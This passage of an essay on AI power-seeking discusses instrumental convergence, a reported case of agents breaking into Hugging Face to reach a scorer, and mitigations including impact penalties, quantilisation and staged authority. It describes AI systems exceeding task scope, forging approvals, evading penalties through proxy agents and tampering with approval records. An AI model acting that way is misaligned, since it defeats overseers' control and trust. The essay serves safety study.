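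(1 − p) × 3/4 > 1/2

so the agent should accept any risk of less than one in three.

Many real choices involve gaining one kind of power and giving up another, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. In a four-outcome version of the case his proof uses, one option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected value of each option if a satisfactory outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

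| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by three of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the chance to favour an outcome. We can't say which option gives an agent more of the power it would seek unless we know which kind it is.

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever its goal. It is much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life. He doesn't claim that future systems will have random goals, and allows that they may have good ones. But he says a 50% chance that the first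 superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### What trained systems have done

The best evidence that trained systems don't treat a goal as justifying any means is that they understand why some means are objectionable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours in order to test cancer treatments as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It answered that it would not, explaining that this would cause needless suffering. Thorstad argues that earlier examples of badly misdirected goals mostly came from much simpler systems, which lacked this understanding.

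But he only asked the model what it would do. About a month after his paper appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside the scope of their tasks. The three-step argument predicts this behaviour, since the agents were given an outcome to achieve and sought means they hadn't been given, in this case information about the scorer. A model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it won't take the action.

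The incident doesn't support the third of Thorstad's claims. The agents sought a particular kind of access for a particular test, and METR's findings do not suggest that they were gathering money or influence for unrelated purposes. In early experiments, such break-ins dropped sharply under OpenAI's production instructions and software. That drop also fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that remains unless somebody counteracts it. It makes the choice of countermeasure important, and one option is to change the goal.

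### Bounded tasks

The simplest change is to give the system a task it can finish. "Get one part by Friday" has a highest possible score, whereas "get as many parts as possible" always leaves room for improvement. A deadline also helps, because an account that takes two weeks to open is useless for a delivery due in four days.

A limit on the outcome is not a limit on the means, however. Suppose each order has an independent 95% chance of arriving. With n orders, the chance that at least one arrives is

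1 − 0.05ⁿ

which is 95% for one order, 99.75% for two and about 99.99% for three. A system that maximises this chance will keep ordering as long as orders are free. After the part arrives, it can still make itself more certain of success by hiring a second technician to check the first. Even a modest price changes this. If each extra order costs the equivalent of one percentage point, the second is worth it, because it adds 4.75 points, and the third is not, because it adds only about 0.24. Bounded tasks therefore work well when means have a price that the system has to take into account, and badly when it can take them for nothing.

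Time limits also make a system less useful. The clinic's manager wants a vaccination service that keeps running, but a system whose goal ends on Friday has no reason to leave money for next month's repairs. If the clinic gives it the longer goal, the system again has a reason to gather resources for later.

A goal can also limit resource use directly. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its own growth. An assistant with only this goal would do nothing, so the goal is useful only as a penalty for resource use while doing some other task.

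### Good enough

Satisficing means accepting any plan that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. An assistant told to accept any plan with at least a 90% chance of delivering the part has no reason to look for a 99% plan or to gather the extra means that plan would require. The clinic gives up the higher chance of getting the part, and this loss may be large if a better plan was available at no extra cost.

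But a satisficing rule doesn't exclude harmful plans. Taking over the clinic's bank account would also give a better than 90% chance of delivery, so it is as acceptable under the rule as an ordinary order. If the assistant picks at random from ten plans that meet the standard, and one involves forging an approval, it has a 10% chance of choosing that plan each time. Over 50 orders, it is almost certain to do so at least once.

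A standard that is safe for easy tasks can require cheating on hard ones, unless the assistant may also report that no permitted plan is good enough. If A's best honest plan had a 50% chance of success, no honest plan would meet a 90% standard, and C's forgery might be the only plan that did.

In one refinement, called quantilisation, the assistant chooses at random among the better plans that a careful person might propose. Suppose one in a thousand of these plans would involve forgery. If the assistant chooses from the best half, the chance of forgery is at most one in 500, even if every forgery looks like a good plan. If it chooses from the best 1%, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The more the assistant improves on ordinary human plans, the weaker the protection, so the method offers little help with tasks that people hardly ever manage.

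### A charge for gaining power

Turner and colleagues' measure also suggests a remedy, which is to charge the system for changing how much it could achieve. For each plan, a developer estimates how well the system could pursue a set of other goals afterwards, compares this with what it could have done if it had stayed idle, and subtracts the difference from the plan's score:

score = chance of success − λ × average change in attainable value

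λ sets the size of the penalty for changing what the assistant could attain. Suppose an ordinary order succeeds 90% of the time and changes what the assistant could attain by 0.02, while opening a bank account first raises the chance of success to 95% but changes what it could attain by 0.4. The ordinary order scores higher as long as λ is more than about 0.13. When λ is 0.1, opening the bank account scores higher, at 0.910 to 0.898. When λ is above 45, even the ordinary order has a negative score, so the assistant scores best by doing nothing.

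A developer can look for a λ between these limits, but the limits will differ from task to task. Useful work often changes what is attainable, which is why people want it done. The comparison with staying idle also depends on predicting what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The kinds of power the penalty covers depend on which other goals the developer chooses. A penalty based on physical goals might miss an assistant's growing influence over the manager.

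The assistant might also avoid the penalty by having something else hold the power. Omohundro considered giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, but wrote that the system might build "proxy agents" to make the changes. An assistant penalized for having a bank account could likewise set up a second program that holds the account and orders refrigerator parts. The assistant's own abilities would barely change, so its penalty would be close to zero.

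### Approving one action at a time

Another approach is to have the system choose whichever action an overseer would rate highest now, with no credit for later results. In the corridor example, this is like scoring the agent only on its next step. Opening an account earns the assistant no credit unless the overseer approves of it, however many parts the account would deliver next year.

When an overseer rates every action, the overseer's foresight limits what the system can do. If the overseer doesn't understand why an odd-looking step is necessary, the system won't take it, even when it would work. Rating every action also takes time, so developers would probably train another model to predict the ratings, and that model would make mistakes.

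An overseer who cares about outcomes can also bring back the reason to gather means. A manager who cares about deliveries may approve an account on Monday, a higher limit on Tuesday and the right to overrule the bookkeeper on Wednesday, because each step looks helpful. The assistant would have gathered a lot of power without planning to. At least a person would have seen each step and could have refused it, which was not true of C's forgery.

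The assistant's incentives also depend on whether it follows the overseer's judgement or the record of that judgement. Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in its register of wins can just change the number. An assistant that maximises its recorded approval can likewise change the record, so it has a reason to gain control of the records. To avoid this, the overseer has to rate an action before the assistant takes it, and the assistant must gain nothing from changing how the overseer rates later actions.

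### "Do your best with what you were given"

An effort-based goal is meant to remove the incentive to seek resources and influence by making extra means irrelevant to success. The Stoic archer succeeds by aiming well with the bow he has, and an assistant with such a goal would succeed by making full use of the means it already has, whether or not the part arrived.

To train a system on such a goal, a developer has to express it as a number. The obvious choice is the assistant's actual return divided by the best return possible with the means it had at the start. Suppose the best honest plan without an account succeeds half the time, and opening an account raises that to 90%. The assistant's average score is then 0.5/0.5 = 1 if it uses only what it was given, and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if it opens the account. The score therefore rewards acquiring extra means, which the goal was meant to make irrelevant.

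The developer could compare the assistant with the best it could do using the means it has now. Opening the account would then bring no advantage, since 0.9/0.9 is also 1. But an assistant that found it hard to use all its means well could make the test easier by getting rid of some. For example, it could cancel its access to the supplier's catalogue so that it had less to do. It is safer to keep the original means as the standard and give no credit for anything achieved with others. The developer would then need a record of what the assistant started with and a way to tell which means produced the result.

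A deeper problem remains, because having tried well is also a state of the world. An assistant that maximises the chance that it tried well has a reason to seek whatever makes that more likely. If it is 98% sure that it has found the best plan its means allow, more computing power might make it 99% sure. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, and to influence any judge that decides what counts as trying. The three-step argument applies to this goal just as well as to the one about refrigerators.

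Developers can avoid this problem by treating "do your best with what you were given" as a rule for choosing actions rather than a result to bring about. A person who keeps promises as a rule will not break one today to ensure that they keep five next year, whereas a person who maximises the number of promises kept might. Similarly, an assistant that follows the rule chooses the permitted action that best serves the task now, and gathering more computing power is not an option unless somebody has permitted it. Tarsney considers agents with this kind of aversion to power and agrees that no instrumental goal would then be certain to attract every agent. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like power as to be averse to it. Developers, however, can try to train the aversion deliberately, though a system rewarded for appearing to follow the rule may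 learn only to satisfy the grader.

The rule also makes the assistant less useful if it stops the assistant from asking for more. A needed $400, and an assistant that gets full marks for doing its best without the money gains nothing by mentioning the need. An assistant scored only on deliveries, by contrast, has a reason to exaggerate the need and ask for more than $400. The clinic could avoid both problems by requiring the assistant to report any missing means and judging the report on its accuracy, whether or not the manager agrees to pay.

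## Must well-disposed AI systems hold influence for things to go well?

A rule such as "do your best with what you were given" can keep an assistant honest without giving it influence over outcomes. Suppose a heatwave breaks the refrigerators of 100 clinics, and the only supplier has 20 parts left. Eighty clinics use assistants like A, which wait a day for a signature. The other 20 use assistants like C, which forge one and order within the hour. All the parts go to the clinics that use C, and the well-disposed assistants, though four-fifths of the total, have no effect on the allocation.

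The same thing could happen on a larger scale. If well-disposed systems are slower, more expensive or more restricted than others, the others may determine what happens to everybody. One response is to give well-disposed systems enough influence to compete. Another is to restrain the badly disposed ones. For example, the supplier could phone every clinic to check its signature, which would remove C's advantage without giving A new powers. So whether well-disposed systems need influence depends partly on whether anybody else can hold the badly disposed ones back.

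### What alignment costs

The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. A's one-day wait is one example, and extra computing is another. If a system has to write two answers to every question so that a checker can throw away the worse one, the tax is roughly 100% of its original computing. If only one question in ten needs a second answer, the tax is roughly 10%.

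In the worst case that markovial and Dakara describe, aligning a system would destroy all its performance, so developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. They expect the real alignment tax to be lower, though not zero.

Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax: getting people to pay it and reducing it. Companies can be persuaded individually to pay, or groups of them can be helped to agree that all will pay. The tax can be reduced by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. The supplier's phone calls are an example of the first approach, since they would make every clinic pay the same tax, and letting managers sign by text message is an example of the second.

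A tax that developers pay once does much less damage than one that slows growth. Suppose well-disposed systems and the people they work for start with 99 units of resources, and badly disposed systems start with 1. If the first group loses half its resources once and both groups then grow at the same rate, it still has 49.5 of every 50.5 units, or 98%. But suppose the first group doubles its resources every year while the second multiplies its own by 2.2. After t years, the first group has

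99 × (2/2.2)ᵗ

times as much as the second, and its lead disappears after about 48 years. With more ordinary growth rates of 10% and 12%, that would take about 255 years.

### Matching a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the idea that aligned systems can keep up with unaligned ones. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if, like money or computing power, it is useful for many goals. Its holders can therefore decide later what to do with it, and many agents would have an instrumental reason to seek it.

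The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Suppose people and their aligned systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group can pursue influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so together they should expect 99%. If one of the 100 competitors were certain to end up with everything, people would still expect 99% on average, but they would have a 1 in 100 chance of losing the whole future.

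If the assumption holds, well-disposed systems don't need to dominate, because their share of influence over the future will match the share of resources they start with. They also don't have to own anything themselves. In the comments on his post, Christiano describes a user who asks an AI to build a profitable company and keep the company and its earnings under the user's control. The user holds the influence, and the system helps to acquire and keep it.

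Wei Dai replied that "assumption" is a misleading word for something that researchers would have to make true. Christiano said he had meant a premise for use in arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name. The difference matters because people can think it worth working to make aligned systems competitive without believing that those systems can compete today.

### Why the careful side might fall behind

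The assumption fails most obviously if alignment is too hard. An unaligned AI would then plan with its full ability, while people would have to rely on systems they couldn't direct. The assumption can also fail if training makes systems better at some goals than others. Profit is easier to measure than how well a system helps people work out what they want, so people who only want profit might get much better help.

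An AI could use some strategies that people can't use safely. An AI that needs neither food nor air could release a dangerous pathogen without harming itself. It might also hide until it was ready, and 99 groups can't respond to a rival they don't know exists. If a small attacker can destroy a much larger defender, starting with 99% of the resources offers little protection.

People also want to spend some of their resources now. Christiano approximates this by counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. An AI that cares more about the distant future would then gain a one-time advantage, not a permanently faster growth rate. Dai objected that even a one-time loss of influence could forfeit much of the future's value, especially if people would later wish they had cared more about the long term. The size of the loss depends on people's starting share of resources.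 If they spend half their resources on the present, a 99% share falls to 98%, but a 50% share falls to a third.

Christiano worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even when developers know how to align AI systems, some may aim for something other than alignment, and whatever values their systems end up with would gain influence.

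Dai's deeper objection concerned "corrigible" systems, which let their users correct them and respect what those users currently want. Users make mistakes, and a system that defers to those mistakes will compete badly against one that plans far ahead for its own goals. Users may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that the relevant preferences are the ones a user would have on reflection, such as to gain flexible influence and stay in control of it. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that the system sounded safe because of the narrow preferences and competitive because of the broad ones. Christiano replied that the narrow methods were only a step in training, and that the deployed system would learn from a still more capable AI that could identify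 which resources were worth having.

Another commenter, riceissa, noted that people often change their minds on reflection, so a system that follows their reflective preferences may displease them now. At the clinic, the manager might refuse to give A an account on Monday but would have agreed after a week's thought. A will be slower than C if it accepts the refusal, but if it opens the account anyway, the manager can't easily tell it from C. Christiano's answer works only if a system can predict what people would want on reflection and they can check the prediction. Otherwise, Dai is right that safety and competitiveness are in tension.

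In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith raised the more basic worry that good values may be at an inherent disadvantage even if developers solve alignment. People who care about beauty or preventing suffering will spend resources on them, while a "locust-like" agent that values only growth can put everything into growing. Patient people could match this by growing first and spending later. But someone who wants to prevent suffering can't postpone all their spending, because they also want to prevent the suffering that happens in the meantime.

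### When every system does its job

The dangers discussed so far come from systems with bad aims or from agents that care only about growth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version of their argument that year as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

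Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than those choices to keep the systems serving people. Shops sell people coffee because people have money, and people have money mainly because their work is useful. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century. If AI systems do the work, then by default most of that money will no longer go to workers.

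States that need taxes, soldiers and clerks have reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and states that live on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the people they come from. An automated force might remove that limit. Similarly, an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it after that.

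Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one often moves the burden somewhere else. Suppose people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing AI companies. They can still buy coffee, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In this way economic power can turn into political power, which can then change the economy again.

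The early stages of disempowerment might look like success. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise before they collapse. People could grow richer while their share of influence shrank, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* draws a similar distinction using China, whose rise makes Americans richer in absolute terms but could leave them worse off if the two countries fight. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get even food or land, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

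Aligned systems may also leave some problems unsolved, because a system that does its users' tasks well will do little for wild animals, or for future digital minds if these can suffer, unless somebody asks it to. We can't assume that it will improve its users' values either. A perfectly obedient adviser to a medieval king, for example, would have helped him persecute heretics. A system can therefore be outcome-aligned with its principal and still produce a bad outcome for everybody else.

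### Would capable aligned systems solve these problems?

The reply *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, who will be people. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments can tax them. Owners can also have AI systems invest for them without letting the systems own anything. If people have the money, they can still decide which films and ideas succeed, even when AI systems produce them all.

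The author finds it hard to see how the heads of a few governments and AI companies would lose control if their systems were truthful. These leaders could ask the systems whether a policy would leave them powerless, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that solving alignment but having all people lose power is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people.

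On this view, it might even be "a grave mistake" to keep decisions from aligned systems that are wiser and less selfish than people. Because the process would be gradual, people would also have time to understand it and get help from very capable AI. Millions of systems could work on alignment much faster than human researchers. If they were aligned enough to make progress on it, their successors would be better aligned and make more progress.

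Much of this depends on powerful people asking for advice and acting on it. Two rival companies might each have a capable, obedient AI. Both tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, but the second adds that its directors must stay in charge. If only the stronger company can survive, the first will probably win, and its directors may no longer control it. If both can survive, the second may lose some business, but its directors will keep control of what remains. The case for expecting gradual disempowerment is therefore strongest where only the most powerful competitor can survive.

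*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also describes a version of the danger that its author finds more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete to sell slightly misaligned systems. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and adopt beliefs that justify giving those systems more control. People who want the truth can still buy truthful systems, but their share of the economy shrinks.

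*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because people without wages stop buying things and may protest, and either could interrupt the investment that progress requires. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI-run firms would buy from one another, but the firms would have to start doing so before human customers stopped buying.

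Both sides think most people could lose much of their influence if their work loses its value. They disagree more about whether an elite would keep power or nobody would. This makes little difference to the clinic's manager if the elite is 50 people in other countries.

### Reasons to keep good systems weak

Well-disposed systems might lose to others, or might help to solve these problems, and either possibility seems a reason to give them more power. The first reason for caution is that nobody can yet verify that a system is well disposed, so in practice the power would go to systems that seem well disposed. Good conduct in a test may not carry over to real work, and training can teach a model to conceal its intentions.

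A mistake also does more harm when the system making it has more influence. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of misreading a new catalogue. If 5,000 clinics each use a separate assistant and their mistakes are independent, about 50 clinics will get the wrong part. If one assistant orders for all of them, there is a 99% chance that every order is right and a 1% chance that all 5,000 are wrong. Both arrangements average 50 wrong orders, but 50 clinics could borrow refrigerators from their neighbours, which would be impossible if all 5,000 had the wrong part.

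An AI system that is well disposed towards its principal may also help that principal dominate other people. A general with an obedient automated army, for example, doesn't have to persuade any soldiers. Giving aligned systems more power can therefore worsen the distribution of power among people. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is sympathetic to handing decisions to AI, but it treats AI-enabled coups as a more serious danger than gradual disempowerment.

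Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing the revenue they generate. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

| | Somebody holds the other systems back | Nobody holds the other systems back |
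|---|---|---|
| Well-disposed systems are weak | People keep control but get less help | The other systems set the outcome |
| Well-disposed systems are strong | People get more help but suffer more if they have misjudged a system | The outcome depends on each side's share of resources, if the strategy-stealing assumption holds |

The top left-hand cell shows that things can go well even when well-disposed AI systems hold little influence, but people or institutions that want a good outcome must have enough influence to restrain the rest. They may need capable AI to do this, since a supplier that receives thousands of orders can't phone every clinic. But a system that detects forged signatures needs only the power to alert the supplier, which is much less than the power to place orders.

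### Influence granted and influence taken

A system has been granted influence if somebody with the right to give it did so knowingly and can take it back. If the manager opens an account for A with a $400 limit, the manager knows the limit and can close the account. If A opens the same account in the clinic's name without asking, it has taken influence, even if it spends every dollar well. Influence gained by deceiving the person who grants it also counts as taken, because that person didn't know what they were agreeing to.

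A well-disposed system has a reason not to take influence, because people can't easily tell a system that takes control to do good from one that takes control for itself and describes its reasons attractively. If well-disposed systems never took influence, people could treat any attempt to do so as a warning. Exceptions would make that warning less reliable, and badly disposed systems could claim them too.

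In Kulveit and colleagues' account, most of the influence AI systems hold is granted, at least at first. Companies and governments hand over decisions because the systems make them faster or better. This becomes a problem when they can no longer take the decisions back. Suppose A has ordered every part for five years, the bookkeeper who used to do it has left, and the suppliers accept only automated orders. The manager still has the right to close A's account, but the clinic would then have no way to get parts. Each step was a genuine grant, but one condition of such a grant is that the manager can take it back, and in practice the manager no longer can.

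### More authority as the evidence grows

People can widen a system's authority in stages instead of keeping it weak forever or trusting it at once. The clinic might let A prepare orders for signature, then spend up to $400 on its own, then manage the monthly repair budget. The clinic would move to the next stage only when A's record justified the larger risk.

Simple statistics give a rough guide. Suppose A places n orders, none of which goes wrong, and each has the same independent chance p of going wrong. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

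(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 30 faultless orders, p could still be as high as 9.5%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%. If the clinic loses the whole payment on a bad order and will accept an average loss of $40 per order, it could set A's limit at about $420 after 30 orders and $4,000 after 300.

This calculation assumes that large orders are like small ones. An incompetent assistant will probably make mistakes with both, so a long record of small orders is good evidence of competence. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because a system with aims of its own has little to gain by stealing $400 and may wait for a larger account. Before a large increase, the clinic would need other evidence, such as tests with simulated accounts that the system can't recognise as tests, or research into the system's internal workings. The clinic should also raise the limit in small steps, so that a system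 that has been waiting can't take much before somebody notices.

The time it takes to gather evidence is part of the alignment tax. A clinic that orders one part a week would need almost six years to record 300 orders, while a less careful competitor could give its model full authority on the first day. A hundred clinics that use the same model in the same way could pool their records and reach 300 in three weeks. They would have to start again, at least in part, when the developer replaced the model.

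People also disagree about how far the stages should go. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues against stopping AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence of "deep alignment". Kulveit and colleagues would also want to know how the replacement affects human influence as a whole. They propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision, and they ask at what point the loss of human influence becomes critical. Even if a thousand clinics each had good evidence for trusting their own assistants, there could be nobody left in the country who knows how to order a refrigerator part. Before each new stage, a clinic should therefore check that it could still go back to the last one, for example by having a staff member place one order a month without the assistant.
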